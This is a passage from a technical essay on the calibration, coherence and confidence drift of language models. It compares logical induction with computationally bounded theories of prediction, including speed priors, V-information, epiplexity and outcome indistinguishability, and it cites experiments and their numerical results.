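| AMC 2024 | 63.3% | 0.128 | 10.7% | 0.398 |
| AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 0.224 | 3.3% | 0.372 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 0.228 | 0% | 0.387 |

Both models have larger calibration errors on the competitions than on MATH. Llama solved none of the AIME 2025 problems, so its calibration error there equals its average confidence, 38.7%. A model that is well calibrated on one set of problems can be badly calibrated on a harder set.

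### Confidence about open problems

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis (the study of curved shapes through differential equations), each of which it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They did this in August 2026, and excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or had faulty statements. The model then had about three weeks to work on the problems, using literature search, computation and many copies running in parallel. It settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs or counterexamples written in the proof-checking language Lean.

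| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

If the model's stated chances had been accurate, it would have settled about 54 problems. Stating 10% for every problem would have given an average squared error of 0.093, compared with the model's 0.351. The stated chances still ranked the problems fairly well. In random pairs of one settled and one unsettled problem, the settled one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often mistook a plausible first reduction for most of a proof. The problem it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

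Selecting problems by their estimated chances makes overconfidence more likely, because the list will include problems whose chances the model happened to overestimate. In the long run, a logical inductor stays calibrated despite such selection, but it does so by learning how earlier claims turned out. GPT-5.6 gave its estimates before the attempts began. They were also estimates of its own success. Someone can be nearly sure that a conjecture is true and have almost no hope of proving it, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the model judges mathematical truth.

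### Dutch books and the laws of probability

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Given a list of whole numbers above 1, half of them prime, a predictor could answer "is it prime?" with 100% or 0% and always be right, but answer "is it composite?" with 50% every time. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the two probabilities for each number add up to 150% or 50%. A coherent predictor can also be badly calibrated, for example if it gives every number on the list a 90% chance of being prime and a 10% chance of being composite. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives general versions of both examples. Kato also proves that calibrated answers must be coherent on average, as in the first example, where the answers to each question average 50%.

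Researchers therefore measure coherence separately, and four tests do this in different ways.

- Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to forecasts of news events. One check is that a claim and its denial add up to 100%.
- *Dutch Books for Language Models* asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. It then computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee.
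- Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities in place of text, with Qwen3.8-27B. The questions concerned whether one sentence follows from another and what medical studies had concluded.
- Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. Suppose a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and its report is true with a 90% chance if it is careful and a 50% chance if it isn't. The report then has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% chance of being true, and a model that gives those three figures should also say 78% when asked directly.

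| Test | Questions | Size of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Prediction markets and news articles | For o1-mini, 52–58% of claim-and-denial pairs were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60% |
| *Dutch Books for Language Models* | 14 claims about each of 100 stock-days | Guaranteed profit per dollar staked: 0.2 cents (GPT-OSS-120B) to 19.9 cents (Mistral Small 3.2) |
| Li and colleagues | 480 claim-and-denial pairs | Average distance from 100%: 6.4 points (Jev), 12.2 (Qwen, stated), 29.3 (Qwen, token probability) |
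| Potash | 90 questions about sources, faults and linked facts | Average gap: 1.5 points (GPT-6.1 Sol), 1.9 (Claude Opus 5.5); the largest, for Claude Haiku 5.5, was equivalent to about 9 points near 50% |

None of these tests used unproved mathematical claims. Some of Potash's questions come close to mathematics because they state every probability needed, so answering them takes only a calculation. On the artificial questions of this kind, every model was almost perfectly coherent. This shows that the models can do short calculations, but not that they stay coherent about calculations too long to finish.

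The stock test shows how a bettor can profit from a small inconsistency in a model's probabilities. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 3.34 percentage points. If a bet on each claim pays a third of a dollar when the claim is true, someone who buys the first two bets and sells the third at the model's probabilities makes 1.1 cents whatever happens. Violations grew when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase them tenfold.

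The size of the measured violations also depends on how testers extract the probabilities. On the same questions, Qwen's average violation was less than half as large when it stated its probabilities as when testers used its token probabilities. The token probabilities favoured "no" for both a claim and its denial in 196 of the 480 pairs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that incoherent answers can come from incoherent beliefs or from a method that fails to capture coherent ones. To separate out the effect of wording, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3's violations mostly changed from one wording to the next, so averaging its answers across wordings would reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash had violations that persisted in every wording.

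Coherence tests can also reveal inaccuracy and miscalibration. In all seven of Potash's models, more incoherent answers tended to be further from the truth. When Li and colleagues asked Jev separately about three labels of which exactly one applied, its probabilities added up to 114% on average. Kato's result implies that Jev's answers about at least one label are miscalibrated, and we can conclude this without knowing any of the correct labels.

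Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair a forecaster by adjusting its answers until they passed a particular check. This made it more consistent on that check, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on the other checks. A forecaster that assigns 50% to everything passes several of the checks, and some of Dragonevskiy's models collapsed into doing this when they trained against small traders.

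### Why a good reasoner's probability should not drift

Suppose a reasoner assigns a claim a probability of 60% and plans to work on it for an hour. The work might turn up a promising argument and raise the probability to 90%, or run into an obstacle and lower it to 30%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average later estimate is 60%, the same as now. If the average were 70%, the reasoner should already say 70%. In a logical induction market, a trader would exploit any predictable rise or fall in the estimates. A sequence of estimates with no predictable drift is called a *martingale*.

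To detect a violation, we have to average over many claims that started at the same probability, including those that turn out false. A single claim isn't enough, because the probability of a true claim should rise as a proof develops.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for drift in six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. A second model read each chain of thought and rated how strongly it favoured a conclusion at each step. The score measures how well the starting rating predicts the change. A score of 0.1 means that a belief that starts 20 points higher rises by 2 points more at the next step. The score should be zero, but it was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for decisions on academic papers and 0.103 for matters of opinion. The models' reasoning therefore tended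 to strengthen whatever view it started from. Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts.

Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain a positive score. If a starting rating is too high by chance, the next one will usually be lower, which pushes the score below zero. But a judge that rates later text as more confident simply because it sounds more settled could produce a positive score. The experiment also included no mathematics. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) used another method, in which Llama-3.1-8B generated answer after answer to the same everyday question. The model's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

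Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the chance that a model's answer would be right if it stopped now from the chance that its final answer will be right. An exact forecast of the final answer can't drift, because it already allows for whatever further reasoning will do, but the chance of being right if stopped now can drift freely, because the answer itself changes. Zhou and colleagues followed the chains of reasoning that were still running on MATH problems. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy if stopped rose by 8.5 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 20 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. This drift makes longer reasoning worthwhile, and it doesn't violate the martingale rule, which applies to the forecast of the final answer.

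In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into the small model's reasoning after it had reached a right answer. The model was right 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, almost as often as without the interruption. A good forecast of its final answer would therefore hardly have changed, even though its immediate answer was usually wrong. The researchers didn't measure the model's confidence, so we don't know whether its stated probabilities would have matched that forecast.

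*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to testing confidence itself. It tracked the probability that Qwen3-VL-8B gave to its eventual answer on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with images. The probability rose at a similar rate whether that answer was right or wrong. An ideal reasoner's probability for the answer it ends up choosing will usually rise too, so the rise alone isn't a fault. But if the rise reflected progress towards the solution, we would expect it to be larger for right answers.

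*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a possible mechanism. If a model commits to a hypothesis early, everything it writes afterwards depends on that hypothesis and will mostly agree with it. If the model's confidence then reflects how consistent the text is, its confidence rises as the text gets longer, while its chance of being right stays the same. The argument assumes that the model commits early. Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that this doesn't always happen, since the small model usually recovered from the false correction.

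### A test on conjectures settled since

A more direct test would be to ask models how likely unproved conjectures are to be true, then check the answers once someone proves or refutes them. A famous example is the Jacobian conjecture, which says that if the derivatives of a polynomial map meet a certain condition, the map has an inverse that is also polynomial. In 2026, a counterexample refuted it in three or more dimensions. We could still ask about it using a model whose training data ended before 2026, with web search switched off.

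If such a model gave the conjecture 95%, its log loss would be 4.3 bits, compared with 0.07 bits if the conjecture had been true. One such miss wouldn't make it badly calibrated, because a well-calibrated reasoner is wrong about one in twenty of the claims it gives 95%. Judging calibration takes hundreds of claims, preferably ones that weren't chosen for their fame.

Suitable collections of conjectures now exist. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol and two stronger models. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these passed a check by another copy of the same model. Adamczewski's *OEIS Open* (2026) used 492 conjectures about number sequences, written in Lean so that a computer can check any solution. Language models settled 147 of them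 on a budget of $50 per attempt. A tester could ask models for the probability that each conjecture is true before they attempt it, though neither project was designed to score such probabilities.

The statements would need careful wording, because some of the counterexamples that Jenne and colleagues collected relied on trivial cases, such as a graph with a single point, that the original mathematicians had probably meant to exclude. A model might rightly assign 95% probability to the intended conjecture and 5% to the sentence as written.

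Testers would also have to avoid scoring only the settled conjectures. Suppose 700 of 1,000 conjectures are true, and a search settles half of the false ones but only a fifth of the true ones. It will refute 150 and prove 140. A model that gave every conjecture a 70% chance of being true would be calibrated over the whole set, but it would look overconfident on the settled ones, of which only 48% are true. Testers could instead ask the model how likely a fixed search is to find a proof, a counterexample or neither, because they will see which of these happens for every conjecture.

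We could also test coherence using related conjectures. The generalised Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a whole family of functions tied to the distribution of primes. It implies the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which concerns one member of that family, so it should never get a higher probability. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions can be extended to four by adding a coordinate that the map leaves unchanged, so the conjecture's probability should never rise with the dimension. We would test for drift by asking the model for the probability of the same claim at fixed points in its reasoning and averaging the changes over all claims, settled or not.

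### Which failures count against logical induction?

No finite set of failures can contradict the logical induction criterion. But anyone who uses it to describe language models should expect the first errors to disappear to be those that a trader could exploit with little computation and that training offers many chances to correct.

Inconsistency between a claim and its denial therefore counts against the description. A trader can detect it by adding the two probabilities, and the training text contains many examples of negation. The failure probably occurs because log loss doesn't directly penalise a mismatch between a model's answers to two prompts, which is also the reason behind Dragonevskiy's theorem about writing style. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because Qwen's violations depended heavily on how testers read its probabilities, and the best models in Potash's test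 were within two points of coherence on average.

Predictable drift would also count against the description. If a model tends to favour more strongly later whatever it favours now, a trader could profit from the very simple rule of buying what it favours now. He and colleagues found this pattern in other subjects, so it would have to be tested with mathematical claims to know whether it counts here.

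Base models that write out their working are underconfident, which shows that the share of sampled chains agreeing on an answer isn't a good substitute for a probability. A reasoner who saw 30 of 50 chains agree on an answer, and knew how often answers with that much agreement had been right before, could still give it a probability of nearly 100%.

The other failures show only that the models fall short of the ideal. A logical inductor might also take a long time to learn how several days of stock returns fit together, and it could be as overconfident as GPT-5.6 about open problems before it had seen how any of its attempts turned out. Calibration improved when Damani and colleagues rewarded accurate confidence, but we would expect that from almost any theory of learning, including logical induction. Logical induction sets no limit on how large these errors can be for a model of a given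 size, so we can't use it to judge whether a calibration error of 0.22 on AIME problems is good or bad.

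## Do standards with a limit on computing time explain more?

Logical induction limits how long its traders may compute each day, but not how many days they may take to profit, so it predicts little about a network of fixed size. Other theories build a limit on computing time into the definition of a good predictor, or require a predictor to pass only a chosen set of tests. We can check these theories against three facts: nobody can compute the $10^{100}$th digit of π, networks do no better than chance on labels made with SHA-256, and language models trained only on text are often well calibrated.

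### Speed priors

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior*, a computable relative of the universal prior that also penalises slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyse his version and a simpler one:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,p\text{ prints }x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes to print $x$. Doubling a program's running time carries the same penalty as adding one bit to its code. All the strings that take more than a million steps to print have a combined probability of at most one millionth.

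If a polynomial-time program generates a sequence, the number of mistakes either speed prior makes grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length. If the source is random and a fast program can estimate its probabilities, the simpler version makes at most about $\sqrt{n \log n}$ more mistakes over $n$ symbols than a predictor that knows the source. Whether Schmidhuber's version has a similar guarantee for random sources is an open question.

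A speed prior predicts even distant digits of π confidently if the digits arrive in order. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first $n$ digits in $n^2$ steps. Its time penalty is $2\log_2 n$ bits, or about 17 bits at the 300th digit. The program therefore outweighs the hypothesis that the digits are random at most about five digits later than it would under Solomonoff induction. Over the first $10^{100}$ digits, the speed prior makes at most about 1,660 mistakes.

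The prediction changes if we ask only for the digits at the Ackermann positions, where logical induction gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%. On the fourth day, the time penalty for computing the digit is already far greater than the 13 bits needed to encode four random digits. If there is no faster way to compute the digits, the hypothesis that they are random keeps the greater weight, and the speed prior also gives each possible digit about 10%. In general, the speed prior treats a sequence of bits as random if printing $n$ of them takes more than about $2^n$ steps.

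A speed prior learns to predict the output of pseudorandom generators. Take a fast generator with 2,000 bits of code and a 128-bit seed. One program in the sum contains the right seed, and it outweighs the coin-flip hypothesis after a little over 2,100 bits of output. The formula penalizes that program for its own running time, but not for the time needed to search the $2^{128}$ possible seeds. If we used a speed prior as a guide, we would therefore predict success where we would expect a real network to fail.

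The speed priors are also slow to compute. The known algorithms take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the simpler one. Filan and colleagues prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time, using a sequence that always contradicts the predictions, much like Putnam's. Schmidhuber's version does take only polynomial time along any sequence that a polynomial-time program generates, but the bound includes a factor of $2^{2\ell}$ for a program of $\ell$ bits, which is about $10^{602}$ for the 1,000-bit π program.

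### Information that a limited observer can use

An encrypted message contains as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the original, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. To someone who can't decrypt it, the message is useless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure this difference with *V-information*:

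$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

$V$ is a chosen family of predictors, such as all networks of a certain size. $H_V(Y)$ is the lowest expected log loss that any of them can achieve on $Y$, and $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest they can achieve when given $X$. If $V$ contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Shannon's measure. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, for example by decrypting a message.

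Suppose $X$ is a random position among the first $10^{100}$ digits of π and $Y$ is the digit there. The position determines the digit, so it carries about 3.32 bits of Shannon information about it. For predictors limited to a trillion steps, the position carries almost no usable information (V-information) unless a shortcut exists for computing distant digits. We can also estimate V-information from a finite sample, with an error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. Researchers still use the measure, for example to compare networks' internal representations in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

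V-information doesn't measure how much a predictor had to learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add this by applying the minimum description length principle with a time limit. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data $X$ within $T$ steps, they take the one with the shortest total description:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

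The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the *epiplexity* of the data. It measures how much structure an observer with $T$ steps can extract. The second term, the *time-bounded entropy*, measures the noise left over. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has little of either.

This definition gives the expected result for pseudorandom generators. If a secure generator stretches a $k$-bit seed into $n$ bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is only $k$. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers the time-bounded entropy is almost $n$, while the epiplexity is barely more than a constant. Unlike the speed prior, their observer is a single program, so it must finish any search through the seeds within its time limit.

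### Measuring epiplexity

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays flat, the area is 3.5 million bits. The estimate comes from prequential coding, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) traces to the statistician Philip Dawid.

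The area isn't a strict upper bound on the length of a program for the network. A more rigorous method trains a student network on text sampled from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify each sample to someone who already has the student. This takes 2 to 10 times as long as measuring the area. The area is usually several times larger than the bit count, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

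One set of experiments used *cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At each step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its value and those of its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the networks had to predict the row's values after 48 steps.

- Rule 15 produces periodic patterns. The networks learned it quickly, so it had little entropy or epiplexity.
- Rule 30 produces chaotic patterns. The networks made no progress, so it had high entropy and almost no epiplexity.
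- Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide. The loss kept falling slowly, so it had moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

All three rules are equally short, and Solomonoff's predictor would learn each of them after a few mistakes. The difference comes from how much a network can predict without simulating all 48 steps. In another experiment on rule 54, networks with small computing budgets did best by predicting the final row directly, and the shortcuts they learned became more complicated as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, networks that worked through the intermediate rows did better. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the short rule.

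In a third experiment, the networks had to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps of rule 30, with $h$ of the starting cells hidden. The loss eventually fell to $h$ bits, the lowest possible, but the computing needed to get there grew exponentially with $h$, as we would expect if the networks tried all $2^h$ possibilities. Neither Solomonoff induction nor logical induction predicts this growth.

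Epiplexity also helped to compare training data. Networks extracted more structure from chess games when the final board came before the moves, although the games were then harder to predict. Networks trained this way later solved chess puzzles as well as those trained with the moves first, and were better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural data, web text had the most epiplexity and small images had the least. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as noise. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

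But the definition and the measurement can give very different results. Suppose the data are strings of 100 bits, each labelled with the parity of a hidden subset of its bits. Gaussian elimination is a short, fast way to find the subset, so under the definition with a polynomial time limit, the labels contain almost no noise after the first hundred or so. Ordinary networks fail to learn the labels, so the measurement would count nearly all of them as noise. The measured value describes what a kind of network learned, but it can't explain why the network learned no more. Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could restrict the definition to models that a given training method can reach. The definition and the measurement would then agree, but the definition would assume what we want to explain.

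### Calibration from loss minimisation

A theory of calibration that uses neither universal priors nor traders explains one of the three facts better. Suppose a network gives 70% to many claims of which only 60% are true. Changing each 70% to 60% would lower its average squared error on those claims from 0.25 to 0.24. Any miscalibrated predictor's loss could be lowered in the same way. No rule that uses only a predictor's stated probabilities can improve them if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. This is true for squared error, log loss and any other loss whose expected value is lowest only at the true probability.

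*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) extends this to imperfect predictors. It considers only gentle corrections, which change nearby probabilities by similar amounts. If no gentle correction can lower the squared error by more than $g$, a measure called the smooth calibration error is at most $\sqrt{g}$. If $g$ is 0.0001, for example, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. The converse also holds approximately, so gentle corrections can't lower a nearly calibrated predictor's squared error by much.

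Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, can minimise log loss and still be badly calibrated. Suppose half the data have label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The fitted curve rises smoothly through the middle, so it gives the wrong probability almost everywhere. Correcting its outputs would help, but logistic regression can't represent the corrected curve.

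A deep network can usually represent such a correction with a few more layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore argue that a well-trained network should already include any easy correction. They don't prove that training achieves this, but the argument fits the history of image classifiers. An earlier generation fitted small training sets perfectly, so lowering the training loss no longer lowered the loss on new images, and those classifiers were poorly calibrated.

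Nakkiran and colleagues apply the argument to the share of a language model's sampled answers that agree. They prove that this share is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind can lower the model's loss. These adjustments raise or lower the probability of all wordings of an answer together, and a model can make them only if it can predict its own mix of answers. They also claim that such a model can easily learn the adjustments and that training will find them, but they prove these claims only in part.

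This theory predicted which models and response styles would be calibrated, including on mathematics, without assuming that the models had unlimited computing time. But calibration is a weak requirement. A predictor that gives every number a 60.8% chance of being squarefree is calibrated on random numbers, and so is one that gives even numbers a 40.5% chance and odd numbers 81.1%. The theory doesn't predict which of the two a network will learn.

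### Tests in place of traders

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, require more of a predictor. Their main examples are forecasts about people, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. A predictor $\tilde p$ passes a test $A$ with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(i, o^*_i) = 1\big] - \Pr\big[A(i, \tilde o_i) = 1\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $i$ is a randomly chosen case, $o^*_i$ is its real outcome and $\tilde o_i$ is a simulated outcome that is 1 with probability $\tilde p(i)$. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests if it passes them all.

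A predictor can pass every efficient test even when the real outcomes are completely determined. If half the patients are certain to survive and no efficient test can tell which half, a predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival passes. A predictor that gives each far digit of π a 10% chance of being 7 also passes if no efficient test can distinguish those digits from random ones. For a secure pseudorandom generator, the predictor should give each bit a 50% chance of being 1. A logical inductor approaches these same probabilities when no efficient trader can predict the outcomes.

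The predictor that uses only whether a number is even fails a simple test, which accepts any multiple of 4 labeled "squarefree". Real multiples of 4 never have that label. The predictor's simulations give it to 40.5% of them, so the test accepts ¼ × 40.5% = 10.1% of the simulated cases, and the predictor fails at any tolerance below 0.101.

Dwork and colleagues start with a predictor, look for a test it fails, correct its probabilities in the direction the test reveals, and repeat until it passes every test. Each correction brings the predictor measurably closer to the true probabilities, so the procedure ends after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. If each test is a circuit with $s$ gates, the finished predictor needs only on the order of $s/\varepsilon^2$ gates, however complicated the real process is.

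This applies to tests that are given a case, an outcome and at most the predictor's probability for that case. Passing such tests is roughly equivalent to *multicalibration*, which means being calibrated within each of many groups as well as overall. A stronger test can also query the predictor's probabilities for other cases, so it can detect a predictor that gives 70% to a claim and 60% to its denial. Exactly one of the two is true, so if the test is given the claim and its denial equally often, half the real outcomes are 1, compared with 65% of the simulated ones.

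These stronger tests can be much harder to pass. Dwork and colleagues prove that for some outcomes, no polynomial-time predictor passes every test in a certain class of fast tests, even though the tolerance shrinks only polynomially. The proof assumes, as most theorists believe, that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no fast randomised algorithm. A network of modest size may therefore be unable to pass every small, fast test.

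| | Logical induction | Outcome indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the predictor? | Every polynomial-time trader | A chosen class of tests |
| When must it succeed? | Eventually, with no deadline | As soon as it is finished |
| What errors are allowed? | Any that give each trader only limited profit | A gap of at most ε on each test |
| Can a finite record show failure? | No | Yes, with a stated confidence |

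The last row matters most for judging networks. By a standard statistical bound, about 350,000 labelled examples are enough to check a million tests to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) studies how the number of examples needed to learn a predictor that passes such tests depends on the class of tests.

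But someone has to choose the tests for outcome indistinguishability, and a network can pass all of them and still miss a pattern that none of them covers. Logical induction's list of traders, by contrast, always includes an efficient trader for that pattern. Outcome indistinguishability is therefore a good way to find where a network fails, but it doesn't predict the failures.

### When the search for the shortest description stops early

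A learner with limited time may also stop before it finds the best model. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this harms the learner's predictions. At each step, the paper's learner picks a single model with a low score and uses it to predict the next symbol. A model's score is its log loss so far plus $\lambda$ times its length.

If $\lambda \ge 1$ and the chosen score is always within $C$ bits of the lowest, the total squared error over an infinite sequence is at most

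$$336\,\lambda\,2^{C/\lambda}\,\frac{1}{w}$$

where $w$ is the weight of the true model. The bound is finite, so the predictions eventually become accurate, but it is very large. For a 20-bit model with $\lambda = 1$, it is about 350 million even if $C = 0$, compared with 14 for Solomonoff's mixture. Each additional bit of slack doubles it. Some sources come within a constant factor of this bound, so a better proof couldn't improve it much.

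The guarantee fails when $\lambda < 1$. Suppose $\lambda = ½$ and the data are 1,000 fair coin flips. A model that stores every flip is about 1,000 bits long and scores about 500, while the fair-coin model scores about 1,000. The learner picks the model with the lower score, which is the one that stores every flip, even though it doesn't help predict the next flip.

The guarantee also fails for every $\lambda$ if the learner only has to come within a fixed percentage of the best score. A model that always assigns heads a probability of 55% loses only 0.7% more bits on a fair coin than the true model. A learner that accepts any model within 1% could keep this one forever, and its total error would grow without limit. This case is closer to practice, because a network whose loss stays slightly above the optimum adds to its total error with every token.

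Pseudorandom data break the fixed-slack condition in the same way. On a million bits from a generator with a short program, the coin-flip model scores a million, and the generator's program with the right seed scores a few thousand at most. A learner without the time to find the seed does worse than that program by almost the whole length of the data. The theory correctly implies that its guarantee no longer applies, but the learner's sensible 50–50 predictions still count as failures by its standard.

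### The unlimited ideals as baselines

Defenders of the unlimited ideals can reply that any limit on computing time is partly arbitrary. A dataset's epiplexity changes with $T$, its V-information changes with the choice of $V$, and a predictor can fail one list of tests but pass another. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that explicit limits on an agent can be ad hoc and hard to apply, so they derive theirs from the agent's place inside a larger computation. Solomonoff induction requires no such limit. Ebtekar and colleagues call it "a formal optimum for inference in the limit of infinite compute". On this view, it is a fixed baseline for measuring how far real systems fall short.

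The defence works well where someone can calculate the baseline. Averaging over every possible generator would predict a small permuted generator after about six outputs, whereas Tao and Barkeshli's network needed 128. Finzi and colleagues compared their networks with the lowest possible loss, which they could calculate because they had made the data. The networks reached that loss when running rule 30 forwards, but never when running it backwards.

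But these baselines average over a known, limited set of sources and use no universal prior. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's loss on text or images, and that loss depends on the choice of universal computer. A predictor with unlimited computation is therefore a useful baseline, but none of these measurements used the universality that distinguishes Solomonoff induction.

A baseline with unlimited computing time also can't show why a network falls short of it. Adding the best known fast method as a second baseline helps to separate a lack of computing time from other causes. The table includes both baselines for two of Lowry-Duda's tasks and one of Singhal and colleagues', with the networks' accuracy in the last column.

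| Task | Solomonoff induction, after limited mistakes | Best known fast method | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a number squarefree, given its remainders? | Nearly 100% | At least 97% | 71% |
| Is μ +1 or −1 for a squarefree number? | Nearly 100% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Parity of 10 hidden bits out of 100 | Nearly 100% | 100% | 51% |

As far as anyone knows, a limit on computing time is enough to explain why the networks fail on the sign of μ. It doesn't explain their failure on parity, since a fast method exists and a small network could represent the answer, so that failure comes from training. A limit on computing might explain the failure on the squarefree task, depending on which limit is used. Polynomial time is more than enough to solve the task, but a four-layer network has far fewer steps than that. Finzi and colleagues think many kinds of computing limit probably matter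 for machine learning, not only the line between polynomial and longer running times, and they give a fixed depth of computation as an example. We could test whether depth is the obstacle on the squarefree task by letting the same network write out its intermediate steps.
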